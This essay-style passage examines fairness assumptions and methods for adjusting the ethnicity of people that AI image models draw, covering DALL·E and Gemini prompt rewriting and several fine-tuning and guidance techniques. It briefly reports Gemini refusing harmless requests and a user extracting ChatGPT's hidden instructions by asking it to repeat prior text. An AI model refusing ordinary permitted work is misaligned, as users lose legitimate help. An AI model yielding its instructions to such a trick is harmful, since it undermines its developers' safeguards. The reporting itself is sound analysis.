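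### Two assumptions about unequal data

People can disagree about what a list of office-holders is evidence of, even when the list is complete and accurate. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes two assumptions that people make about unequal data, often without noticing.

Friedler and colleagues were writing about decisions such as college admissions. A college may want to select students for their potential, but it can't observe potential directly, so it has to rely on grades or test scores. They call the hidden qualities the "construct space", the measurements the "observed space" and the outcomes the "decision space".

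One assumption is "what you see is what you get", which means that the measurements closely reflect the hidden qualities. To make "closely" exact, they compare how far apart two people, *p* and *q*, are in the hidden quality with how far apart they are in the measurements:

|d(p, q) − d̂(g(p), g(q))| ≤ ρ

Here g is the process that turns a person into a measurement, d is the distance between two people in the hidden quality, and d̂ is the distance between their measurements. The distortion is the smallest ρ for which this holds for every pair of people. Someone who believes that "what you see is what you get" thinks the distortion is tiny, perhaps 0.01.

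The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups are alike in the hidden quality, so any large difference between their measurements must come from distortion. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) states both assumptions formally. If Y′ is the hidden quality, Y the recorded one and Z a person's group, then "what you see is what you get" means that Y′ = Y, and "we're all equal" means that Y′ is independent of Z. In the paper's example, if the police arrest members of one group more often for the same crime, arrest records will overstate how often that group reoffends. But researchers usually can't measure the true rate, so they have to assume something about it.

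For leaders, the hidden quality would be something like fitness for office, and the measurement would be who held office. History offers an unusually good check on that measurement. The Fifteenth Amendment, which barred states from denying the vote by race, became law on 3 February 1870, and Hiram Revels became the first Black senator 22 days later. His abilities had hardly changed in those three weeks. Three senators tried to keep him out by arguing that he had not been a citizen long enough, but they lost by 48 votes to 8. Blanche Bruce, who had escaped slavery at the start of the Civil War, followed him in 1875.

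The Senate had no Black members from 1881, when Bruce left, to 1967. The Congressional Research Service's *African American Members of the U.S. Congress* (2020) describes this 86-year gap as the longest. Fitness for office can't plausibly have disappeared from a population of millions for that long and then returned, so "what you see is what you get" is wrong as an account of who was fit to serve in the historical Senate.

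This doesn't prove that "we're all equal" is right in every respect. Friedler and colleagues point out that a college must decide at what point in a person's life to measure ability. Two groups could be alike at birth but, because one had worse schools, unequal at 40 in education, money and connections, all of which affect who can run for the Senate. *What Is Fairness?* (2022) argues more generally that people differ in countless ways, so calling two of them equal always depends on a judgement about which differences should count.

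The assumptions affect the choice of reference. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) sorts methods for ranking people, such as job candidates, by the assumption they rely on. Methods that aim for equal outcomes and distrust the data belong with "we're all equal", while methods that aim for equal treatment and trust the data belong with "what you see is what you get". A similar distinction applies to pictures of leaders. Someone who thinks the list of past senators reflects fitness will want outputs to follow the list, while someone who thinks the groups are alike will want outputs to match each group's share of the population, so about 14 in 100 senators would be Black. If two groups are equally fit but one is four times larger, the larger group should have about four times as many senators rather than an equal number.

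A supporter of preserving the pattern can argue, without making either assumption, that pictures should resemble past senators because those people held the office, whether or not they deserved it. This position is consistent, but anyone who takes it can no longer suggest that the pattern reflects merit.

### The past without discrimination

If exclusion distorted the record, the best reference may be the record as it would have been without exclusion. Population shares give a rough estimate of that record. Black Americans have made up between about 10% and 19% of the population at every census since 1790. If they had held Senate seats in proportion, at least about 200 of the 2,018 senators would have been Black, instead of 14.

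That calculation assumes that each group wins seats in proportion to its population, which elections don't guarantee. In 1880 the Senate had 76 seats and Black people were about 13% of the population, so their proportional share would have been 10 seats. But they were a majority in only a few states, including Mississippi and South Carolina. If the law had treated everyone equally but people had still preferred leaders of their own race, those two states might have sent four Black senators and most others none. Choosing between 4 and 10 requires deciding whether "no discrimination" means only fair laws or also voters who don't care about race.

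The result also depends on which wrongs the calculation removes. Removing the barriers to voting after 1870 would raise the number of Black senators. But if the calculation removes slavery, slave traders would never have shipped most of the ancestors of today's Black Americans across the Atlantic. The United States might have had few Black citizens and few Black senators, which is not what people who favour this reference have in mind. Removing the old limits on immigration would make the Asian American population larger. The earlier the imagined history departs from the real one, the less anyone can say about who would have lived in the country.

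Narrower estimates are more realistic. Researchers can compare places or periods with and without a particular barrier, such as a literacy test for voters, and estimate how many more Black officials took office once it was gone. Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War, is a partial example, with seventeen African Americans serving in Congress. But violence against Black voters continued throughout, so more would probably have served under a fair system.

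There is strong evidence that there would have been many more than 14 Black senators if the law had let Black citizens vote and stand for office freely, but not enough to calculate an exact counterfactual share for a model to match. A developer who wants such a share would in practice have to use the population share, and should say that it rests on an assumption.

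## Rewriting the request, and how it failed in Gemini

A developer who has chosen a reference, such as each group's share of the population, still has to make the output match it. The easiest way is prompt rewriting, which leaves the image model unchanged. Software adds words to the request, or a language model rewords it, before the image model receives it. OpenAI began doing this in 2022. Google's Gemini almost certainly did it too in 2024, when it drew Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms.

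### The steps

Suppose a user types "a portrait of a senator". A simple rewriting system would work like this:

1. Check whether the request calls for a person. "A bowl of fruit" would go straight to the image model.
2. Check whether the request states an ethnicity. "A Korean American senator" would also go straight through.
3. Draw a group at random from a list, using a probability set for each group.
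4. Insert the result, so that the request becomes, say, "a portrait of a Latino senator".
5. Send the new request to the image model.

The choice of reference sets the probabilities in step 3. If the picture has several people, steps 3 and 4 repeat for each person. Slides by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer show examples of the resulting text, such as "A man of African descent is pointing to a screen". A chatbot can also do all this without separate steps, because its developers can write the rules in ordinary English and leave the language model to apply them. The same method would work for stories.

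There are decent reasons to rewrite requests. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* points out that a chatbot often has no information about who is using it or whom that user expects to see, so offering a range of people makes it more likely that at least one picture suits. Rewriting also costs less than filtering billions of captioned pictures or training the model further, according to The Washington Post (2024).

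But none of the five steps checks whether the subject had a known ethnic make-up. "A portrait of a Founding Father" calls for a person and states no ethnicity, so the system would treat it just like "a portrait of a senator".

### DALL·E 2 and the words on the signs

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a "new technique" for its image model DALL·E 2, which applied to prompts like "firefighter" that describe a person without specifying race or gender. In the company's own tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

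The announcement didn't explain the technique, but users soon worked it out. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research entered the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". The resulting picture, described in New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), showed a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". The system had apparently added the word to the end of his prompt, and the image model drew it on the sign.

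A spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that OpenAI added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". The world's population is an odd reference distribution for many requests about leaders. Roughly six in ten people live in Asia, so if the system applied those weights to "a United States senator", most of the senators it generated would look Asian.

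*A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) says critically that the technique "did not fix the model but the user". It is true that the model was no less skewed than before, but a user who wanted a varied set of firefighters may not care which part of the system provided it. The objection is stronger when applied to OpenAI's secrecy about the technique, because someone comparing pictures from before and after the announcement could easily have concluded that OpenAI had improved the model.

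### The instructions for DALL·E 3

Rewriting became routine with DALL·E 3 in October 2023. Users made their requests to ChatGPT, and its language model, GPT-4, wrote a detailed prompt for the image model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that people in pictures from an early trial were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI responded by tuning ChatGPT's instructions so that it would describe a wider range of people.

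The same document reports side effects. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human traits to things that weren't human. An ethnic word could also affect the wrong person. In one test, the prompt specified an ethnicity for a male guitarist but not for the woman playing the violin beside him. When the guitarist was "Asian", the violinist tended to look Asian too, but when he was "African", her appearance did not change to match his.

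OpenAI compared six ways of rewriting requests and scored how often each followed the company's guidelines. Untuned instructions scored 60.8, tuned instructions alone scored 64.0, and tuned instructions followed by a second language model scored as high as 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, the second lowest of the six, partly because the second model would have made users wait longer. It cautions that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

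In December 2023, Derek Leben got ChatGPT to reveal the instructions by asking it to repeat all the words above his message. Conitzer and Leben quote the reply in a February 2024 essay for the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The instructions required the language model to specify each person's descent and gender, and to "Use all possible different DESCENTS with EQUAL probability". The examples of descents were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White.

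That list of six examples includes both "Caucasian" and "White", which usually mean the same thing, so a system that chose evenly from it would make a third of people white and none East Asian. The instructions also called for choices "grounded in reality", but equal shares don't match the makeup of most occupations in most countries. And a language model told to use equal probabilities may not do so, since such models often repeat the same few types of worker.

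The quoted rule also made no exception for historical subjects. If the system had applied it literally to a picture of four American founders, each founder would have had a one-in-three chance of being a white man, and all four would have been white men in an average of 1 picture out of 81.

A month after Leben saw the rule, Conitzer found that it was gone, and neither knows why OpenAI removed it. They consider equal shares the extreme option. They think a company that adjusts its pictures would do better to match each group's share of the population or its share of the people who do the job.

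### Gemini's founders, popes and soldiers

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024, using the image model Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were posting results like these.

| Request | People in the pictures |
|---|---|
| "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" | A Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with darker skin |
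| "an image of a pope" | An Indian woman and a Black man |
| "an image of a Viking" | A non-white man and a Black woman |
| "a German soldier from 1943" | A white man, a Black man and an Asian woman |

The first three come from a viral X account whose posts The Washington Post described. A colleague of Robertson's at The Verge got a version of the fourth. Asking for accuracy didn't necessarily help. The pictures in Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) came from a request for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king".

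Some of these errors were more serious than others. The founders were particular men, all of them white. The Catholic Church doesn't allow women to become pope, but an invented pope could well be a Black man, and The Washington Post noted that several cardinals then seen as possible successors to Pope Francis were Black men from African countries. The Post's defence of the Vikings was weaker. It cited their trade routes to North Africa and evidence of Black people in Britain at the time, which make a Black Viking possible but hardly typical.

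Some complaints were about pictures of present-day people. A former Google employee asked for "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman" and received pictures almost entirely of women of colour. Gemini also refused some requests, including Robertson's for "an American president from the 1800s", and Stratechery found that it seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men.

It is unclear how often Gemini failed in these ways. When Robertson asked for "the Founding Fathers" on 21 February, the pictures showed almost exclusively white men. A reporter at The Washington Post got pictures of white people for six ordinary requests, including an engineer and a teacher. People shared the most startling pictures, so we can't infer the failure rate from the famous examples.

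Google responded quickly, writing on X on Wednesday 21 February that generating a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". By the next day, when Morris (2024) reported on the complaints in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, Google had stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, and the pictures were also being used in political attacks. Google published Raghavan's explanation that Friday.

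### Google's explanation and its gaps

Raghavan named two errors. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the images of Black founders. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and wrongly treated harmless requests as sensitive, which explains at least some of its refusals.

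Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Gemini, wrote that Google would keep varying the people shown for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, to reflect its global users, and would tune the system further for historical prompts. Raghavan added that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce one. So Google's stated policy was to follow the historical record where there is one, follow the user's request when it specifies an ethnicity, and vary the people shown in other cases. Gemini's pictures had broken the first two parts.

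The post left out most of what an outsider would need to check it. It didn't explain how the tuning worked, what shares of each group Google was aiming for, how Google had tested the feature before release or how many pictures had gone wrong. An Associated Press story carried by WSVN noted that the post named none of the offending pictures. Google also declined to answer questions from The Washington Post.

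Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, suggested two possible mechanisms to the newspaper. Google might have added ethnic terms to prompts without telling users. Or Gemini might have generated more pictures than it displayed, say ten, and ranked those of darker-skinned people first, so that the four it displayed showed mostly dark-skinned people.

Sorting finished pictures seems unlikely to explain the non-white founders, because it can only select from pictures that the model has already drawn. Suppose that 2% of the founders drawn by the untouched model were non-white, which is a guess. The chance of finding four non-white founders among ten pictures would be about 1 in 33,000. Hidden words added to the request would explain the results much more easily. Platformer reported that Gemini was rewriting prompts, and Ars Technica thought so too, partly because a user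 claimed to have got Gemini to describe the process. Gemini's captions also described the senators as "diverse", which suggests the same explanation.

Google's leaders later blamed the company's procedures. In the memo to staff that NPR (2024) reviewed, chief executive Sundar Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience in San Francisco that "it was mostly due to not thorough testing", Fortune (2024) reported.

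Brin's explanation is plausible, but the choice of test requests may have mattered more than the amount of testing. A team that tried only "a doctor" and "a teacher" would have seen varied people and concluded that the feature worked. More tests of that kind would not have revealed that the same behaviour is a fault when the request is for a Founding Father. Researchers have since built benchmarks that include historical requests. Dave Willner, who had recently led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but that Google's staff probably lacked the resources to solve it in the time available.

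Gemini did not generate pictures of people for six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reported their return on 28 August. Google's *New in Gemini* says they would come back with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying subscribers writing in English. Google mentioned better evaluation sets and "clear product principles", and ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals. It didn't mention ethnicity, so users still could not tell what ethnic mix Gemini was meant to produce.

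### The same mistake at Meta

Meta's image generator, Imagine, was making similar pictures a week after Google's pause. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) describes racially mixed founders and Black popes, and reports that the prompt "a group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women. A request for professional American football players produced only women.

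Meta may have introduced a fix over the following weekend, according to PetaPixel's *Meta's AI Image Generator Accused of Making 'Woke' Pictures Like Google* (2024). Meta's Imagine also blocked certain words, including "Nazi" and "slave". Blocking words prevents accurate pictures as well as embarrassing ones. For example, a teacher could not have used the word "slave" to request a picture of the founders alongside the people they enslaved.

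Two large companies made the same mistake, which suggests that it came from the method rather than something specific to Google. Ars Technica had already noticed signs of inserted diversity terms when it tested Imagine in December 2023.

### Letting the user set the target

Hidden targets were part of the problem in all these cases. In April 2026, Nizam and Davis proposed a form of rewriting in which the user chooses the target and can check the result against it.

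The user picks equal shares, real figures for a country or the world, or a mix of their own. For real figures, a language model (GPT-4o in the tests) supplies each group's share of the occupation, with sources and a confidence rating. If the rating is too low, the tool uses equal shares of six skin types instead. The tool then divides the batch according to the shares rather than drawing groups at random. For 50 pictures and a target of 20% for one group, it writes ten prompts naming that group. It records the target so anyone can compare it with the pictures.

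To make that comparison, Nizam and Davis add up the squared gaps:

error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the share of group i in the pictures and qᵢ is its share in the target. The groups are faces with light, medium and dark skin. If the target is a third of each, a set that matches it has an error of 0 and a set with only light skin has an error of 0.67. A split of 59% light, 33% medium and 8% dark gives about 0.13, while 46%, 33% and 21% gives about 0.03.

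The table shows their average errors for 30 occupations with an equal target. They made 50 pictures per occupation with the plain prompt and 50 with the rewritten ones.

| Model | Plain prompt | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

The change was largest for high-status occupations, such as chief executive and doctor. In the main model, Realistic Vision, the two darkest skin types rose from under 2% of the people shown in those jobs to 30%. For low-status jobs, where dark skin had been too common, the darkest type fell from 34% to 18%, so the correction did not simply make everyone darker.

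These are good results for skin tone, but they don't show whether the pictures matched a target for ethnicity. When a user asks for the ethnic mix of American doctors, the tool writes prompts using racial labels, but the researchers can report only that skin tones moved in the expected direction. The language model may also supply wrong figures for the mix. Nobody checked whether the added words also changed clothing, setting or expression, which could introduce stereotypes into a more varied set of senators.

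Dividing the batch also works poorly when the batch is small. With a target of 14% Black senators, a batch of three pictures should include 0.42 Black senators, which always rounds to zero. A batch of four should include 0.56, which rounds to one, or 25% of the batch. Random drawing avoids this problem, since about 36% of batches of three would include at least one Black senator. A chatbot that returns a single picture has nothing to divide, so it would have to draw at random.

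The approach addresses the complaint about hidden changes, because the user sees the target and can replace it. But it doesn't prevent the error that embarrassed Google. A user who set equal shares and asked for the founders would presumably get another mixed group. The tests covered present-day occupations and general descriptions such as "a smiling person", but no requests about the past.

### One instruction, five models

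Users can also try a much simpler kind of rewriting by asking for diversity in the prompt. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, from September 2025, compares plain prompts such as "A CEO in an office" with versions that added explicit instructions to be diverse. The researchers made ten pictures per occupation with each version. The results for chief executives were as follows.

| Model | Plain prompt: Asian / Black / white | With diversity instruction: Asian / Black / white |
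|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 80% / 10% / 10% | 40% / 20% / 40% |
| Grok-2 | 10% / 0% / 90% | 50% / 20% / 30% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% / 0% / 100% | 20% / 20% / 60% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% / 0% / 100% | 50% / 50% / 0% |
| Imagen 4 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 89% / 11% / 0% |

Asking for diversity raised the share of white chief executives in DALL·E 3's images, because most had looked Asian without the request. Imagen 4's chief executives went from all white to none white. Grok-2 still produced some white chief executives, but no white nurses, software engineers or teachers. The request also affected gender, making every chief executive from DALL·E 3 and Grok-2 a woman.

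Ten pictures are too few to give precise percentages. Four white faces out of ten are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The percentages also leave out faces that the annotators saw as Latino or Middle Eastern. But a swing from all white to none is far too large to be chance, and the models clearly responded differently.

Part of the reason is that adding a word doesn't guarantee the matching face. The share of group *a* in the pictures is

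p(a) = Σ w(b) · r(a | b)

where w(b) is how often the system adds the word *b*, and r(a | b) is how often the model draws group *a* when it gets that word. A developer who rewrites prompts controls only w. Suppose a rule adds "white", "Black" and "Asian" a third of the time each (the response rates here are invented). A model that always follows the word draws a third of people as white. If another model follows "Black" and "Asian" but treats "white" as "Asian" half the time, its white share is 17%. A third model that ignores the added word half the time, and draws a white person whenever it does, ends up at 67%.

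Nizam and Davis found an example of uneven responses when they tested EntiGen, an older method that rewrites prompts with fixed wording. It made the skew worse, raising the average error from 0.129 with plain prompts to 0.378. Of the people it produced in high-status jobs, 78% had dark skin, when the target was a third. They argue that because captions often mention dark skin but rarely mention light skin, words for dark skin have a strong effect and words for light skin have almost none. This can't fully explain the result, because if words for light skin had no effect, doctors should have stayed light-skinned by default whenever the prompt used them. Perhaps any mention of skin colour makes a model draw darker skin, since captions seldom mention skin colour unless it is dark.

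The word "diverse" also causes problems because it describes a group, but an image model draws each portrait separately and has to turn "a diverse CEO" into one face. In captions, "diverse" probably appears most often beside pictures that include people who aren't white, so the model may treat the word as a description of someone's looks. Ten separate portraits can then all show people who aren't white. OpenAI seems to have run into a similar problem, since its 2023 instructions for DALL·E 3 told ChatGPT not to use the words "various" or "diverse" and to name a descent for each person instead.

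Commercial services can also rewrite prompts themselves, so a user's instruction may be the second one added to the request. This might help explain why DALL·E 3's images of chief executives showed mostly Asian people here when the user added no instruction, whereas OpenAI's own test of the model, on other prompts, found that 90% of individuals were white.

Naming one group per picture avoids the trouble with "diverse", but it only works if the model follows the prompt. Staff at the Milwaukee Independent repeatedly specified Ezekiel Gillespie's ethnicity, and DALL·E kept drawing a white man.

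## Changing the model: training data, fine-tuning and guidance during generation

When a model ignores a stated ethnicity, as DALL·E did with Ezekiel Gillespie's, the developer has to change the model itself or the way it generates pictures. They can add training pictures, train the model toward a target, edit its response to a particular job title, or steer each picture as it forms. Nizam and Davis point out that ordinary users mostly can't use these methods because they can't see or alter a commercial model's internals.

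### Adding training examples

An obvious way to correct a model trained on skewed data is to train it further on different pictures. Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023), at the software company Runway, did this with synthetic pictures in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*. They combined 57 ethnicities and 170 professions with genders, ages and settings to make about 89,000 prompts, and used Stable Diffusion XL to generate a picture for each. They then fine-tuned the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 on those pictures and tested it with 340 prompts that mentioned neither ethnicity nor gender, generating ten pictures for each.

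They also tried smaller sets with different mixes of skin tone. The table shows the people that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated after training on each set.

| Added pictures | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 2% | 18% |
| 11,900 of light-skinned people | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| 11,900 of medium-skinned people | 66% | 32% | 1% |
| 11,900 of dark-skinned people | 13% | 6% | 81% |
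| 35,600 of all three | 39% | 26% | 34% |

The balanced set brought the output fairly close to equal thirds, while the dark-skinned set replaced the skew toward light skin with a similar skew toward dark skin. The mix of pictures seems to matter more than the quantity, because 61% of the people generated still had light skin after training on all 89,000 pictures. Small differences in the table mean little, because the software that judged skin tone agreed with human labels on only 63.4% of a sample of 750 pictures.

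Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew more dark-skinned people when the training captions named each person's ethnicity and gender, but Stable Diffusion XL improved more when the captions left them out. The researchers don't explain why. One possibility is that a model trained on captions like "a Nigerian doctor" learns to link dark skin with "Nigerian" rather than with "doctor".

A model trained on another model's pictures can also pick up its stereotypes. Runway's training set came from Stable Diffusion XL, and AlDahoul and colleagues found that the Middle Eastern faces generated by that model looked very similar to one another.

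In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it planned a similar change, adding more diverse examples to the post-training of GPT-4o's image generation to improve results "in the coming months". The company's September 2026 document on ChatGPT Images 2.5 mentions "diverse datasets" but gives no figures for the ethnicity of the people the model draws, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the plan worked.

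### Fine-tuning toward target shares

Adding pictures pushes the output in some direction without fixing where it ends up. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained a model on the shares themselves. The difficulty is that a target such as "25% Black" doesn't make any single picture wrong, so the training has to judge a whole batch at once. It works like this:

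1. The model draws a batch of pictures, such as 32, from one prompt.
2. A face classifier estimates the probability that each person belongs to each group.
3. The software draws 32 group labels at random from the target distribution. It pairs them with the faces so that the faces would need as little change as possible to fit their labels.
4. It works out which label each face would get most often over many such draws.
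5. If a face would get the same label at least 80% of the time, training pushes the model to make that face fit the label. Other faces get no push.

The quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is

L_align = (1/N) Σ 1[cᵢ ≥ C] · CE(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

N is the number of pictures, xᵢ is one picture, and h(xᵢ) is the set of probabilities the classifier assigns to it. yᵢ is the label the face gets most often, and cᵢ is how often it gets that label. C is the threshold, 0.8 in the experiment on race. The term 1[cᵢ ≥ C] equals 1 when the face passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the classifier assigns a low probability to group yᵢ.

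Suppose the target is half white and half Black, and the classifier gives four senators probabilities of being white of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 (invented numbers). The fourth face needs the least change to look Black, so it is labeled Black whenever at least one of the four labels is "Black", which happens 94% of the time. The third face is labeled Black only when at least two of them are, which happens 69% of the time. With a threshold of 80%, training pushes the fourth face toward looking Black, keeps the first white and does not push the middle two either way.

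Two more terms in the full loss keep the pictures close to the original model's output and the faces realistic. Training took about 48 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others, including "senator". They measured skew as the average gap between the shares of each pair of groups. It is 0 when all groups have equal shares. When everyone belongs to one group, it is 0.5 for four racial groups and 1 for gender.

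| Model | Racial skew | Gender skew |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Trained on race only | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Trained on gender only | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Trained on both | 0.09 | 0.16 |

If the three smaller groups were equally common, a racial skew of 0.42 would mean the largest group made up 88% of people, and a skew of 0.12 would mean 43%. That is a large change, especially for occupations that were not in the training set. The effect was weaker for captions taken from the web, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", where training on both attributes lowered racial skew from 0.39 to 0.30.

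The researchers used four racial groups, with white, Middle Eastern and Latino people combined into one because the classifiers struggled to tell some groups apart. The model could therefore match its target perfectly without generating any Latino senators. The researchers also tested only equal shares for race. For age, they aimed for 25% older people and got 24.8%, so an uneven target for ethnicity is probably feasible.

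A model trained to get certain labels from a classifier can learn to produce images that the classifier mislabels. When the researchers adjusted the part of the model that draws the picture, the classifier labeled some faces as one gender while the lead author saw the other. They recommend adjusting the part that interprets the text instead, because this seemed to cause fewer mismatches.

### Editing a concept inside the model

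*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that calculates new weights for an image model directly instead of training it. The model turns the words of a request into lists of numbers called embeddings, and grids of weights turn each embedding into signals that affect the picture. The method changes those weights so that a job title produces a different signal.

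For a job with embedding c, the new signal is

v* = W_old (c + α₁a₁ + … + αₚaₚ)

where W_old is the original grid of weights and a₁ to aₚ are the embeddings of group names such as "Black" and "Asian". Each α sets how strongly the new signal leans toward that group. The method then finds the weights W that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

E is the list of jobs to edit and P is the list of concepts to protect. The first part brings the edited jobs close to their new signals, and the second keeps the protected concepts as they were. A single formula gives the answer in under a minute. The software then generates sample images, compares the shares with the target and adjusts each α. Once a job is within five percentage points of its target, the software moves it to the protected list.

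Across 35 occupations, the average deviation from an even gender split fell from 0.67 to 0.22, where 0 is an even split and 1 is all one gender. For race, Gandikota and colleagues showed pictures from before and after editing but gave no numbers, because they thought sorting faces by race was too error-prone.

Shen and colleagues found that concept editing lowered racial skew only from 0.42 to 0.40. They edited 37 occupations and then measured skew on a different list of 50, which is a hard test for this method. The result mainly suggests that an edit doesn't carry over to jobs outside the edited list. A developer who edits "chief executive" may also need to edit "company president" and "head of the firm".

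Naming an ethnic group in a prompt can also affect other traits, such as gender. When Gandikota and colleagues requested "a native american person", 96% of the people drawn were men, compared with 48% for "a black person". Shifting a model's images of "chief executive" toward "Native American" would therefore probably add mostly men.

*ACE* (2025), a later editing method, reports gender bias 27% lower on average than the best method it was compared with, and uses case studies to show that it can reduce racial bias at the same time.

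### Editing the encoded request

A developer can also alter the embedding of each request without changing the model's weights. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compares the embeddings of prompts that name a group, such as "an Asian man holding a phone", to find the directions in which they differ by group. For each new request, the software removes most of the embedding's component along those directions. It then adds a random shift along one of them, because otherwise the model tends to draw people who look like a blend of groups.

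They tested this on Stable Diffusion 3 with 100 professions and five racial or ethnic groups. Their score is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and 1 when all groups are equally common. The last column converts the score into the share of the largest group, assuming no other group exceeds 20%.

| Method | Score for race | Implied share of largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.193 | 85% |
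| Instruction to avoid bias | 0.266 | 79% |
| FairImagen | 0.389 | 69% |
| Separate prompts naming each group | 0.444 | 64% |

FairImagen clearly helped, but the pictures were still far from even. The last row is odd, because naming every group equally often in the prompts should have given a score close to 1. Either Stable Diffusion 3 often failed to depict the named group or the classifier often mislabelled the face. If the classifier mislabelled many faces, FairImagen may have worked better than its score suggests.

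Correcting race and gender together made pictures of chief executives more varied in both respects, but it also made the image backgrounds and style less consistent.

*Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) takes a similar approach with the newer model FLUX, using a method that needs no extra training. It scores the racial and gender variety of 100 pictures per profession and checks whether they still show the profession. Its method and the others it tested tended to increase variety considerably.

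### Guidance during generation

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, act later, while the picture is forming. Each time the model removes some noise, ordinary guidance compares a noise estimate that uses the request with one that ignores it, and exaggerates the difference. Fair Diffusion adds a third term:

ε̄ = ε(z_t) + s_g [ε(z_t, c_p) − ε(z_t)] + γ(z_t, c_e)

- ε̄ is the final noise estimate for the step.
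- z_t is the unfinished picture at step t.
- ε(z_t) is the estimate that ignores the request.
- c_p is the embedding of the request, and ε(z_t, c_p) is the estimate that uses it.
- s_g sets how strongly the picture follows the request.
- c_e is the embedding of extra instructions, such as "female person" and "male person".
- γ is the added push toward one instruction and away from another.

The software checks the request for a job title listed in a table that a developer or user has filled in. If it finds one, it randomly chooses which way to push the image, using probabilities set in advance. For a target of 14% Black senators, it would push toward "Black person" in 14% of pictures and would have to push away from it in the rest, because the model draws some Black senators without any push.

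Friedrich and colleagues tested more than 150 occupations with 250 pictures each. In both the mostly male and the mostly female occupations, guidance brought the median share of women to between 46% and 54%. They measured only gender, but for ethnicity they showed examples, such as a more varied set of firefighters. In these examples, guidance also has an advantage over rewriting because it changes the person while keeping the rest of the picture much the same.

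The method's weak point is its table of job titles. Shen and colleagues note that the method has no effect on occupations missing from the table. If the table lists "senator", the method would presumably also alter images of "a senator in 1850", making them less faithful to the historical record.

*FairGen* (2025) adapts the guidance during generation so that the images follow any target distribution the developer chooses. It does not specify which distribution would be fair.

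Corrections at this stage can also overshoot. For *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), two people labelled 600 pictures of chief executives, firefighters and nurses from an original model and 600 from a corrected one. Almost all the original nurses were women, but only 13% were after the correction for gender. That correction also made the nurses more ethnically varied and raised the elderly share from almost none to 33.5%, although it was not meant to change ethnicity or age. Every correction in the study changed at least one other attribute.

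### Where the methods stand in 2026

Prompting can still reduce bias more than fine-tuning does. *BiasIG* (2026) compared two prompt-based methods with a fine-tuning method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and one of the prompt-based methods did best, improving the model's implicit bias score by 7.8%. Shen and colleagues report a much larger fall in racial skew, but the two tests measure different things, and the BiasIG score isn't specific to ethnicity.

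*BiasIG* also found that faster versions of Stable Diffusion XL, trained to imitate it, were more biased than the original. A company that corrects a model and then releases a faster copy would need to test the copy separately.

Most of these results come from open diffusion models that are several years old, and some of the methods may not transfer to newer models. GPT-4o, for example, does not generate images by diffusion, according to OpenAI. The guidance equation adjusts a noise estimate, so it would need a different form for such a model. Fine-tuning and adding examples should still work in principle.

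### Language models

Developers can adjust the ethnicity of characters in stories in similar ways. The simplest is to train the model further on stories in which each ethnic group makes up its target share of the characters. If 14% of the senators in those stories are Black, ordinary training pushes the model toward making roughly 14% of its own senators Black.

In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Shen and colleagues note that this method is well established for language models but has received less attention for image models.

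Preference training is an awkward way to set shares, because judges compare single answers. A story about a white senator and one about a Korean American senator can be equally good, and neither shows what the other 98 stories contain. In the standard mathematical account, training that also holds the model close to its earlier behaviour ends at

new share ∝ old share × exp(r/β)

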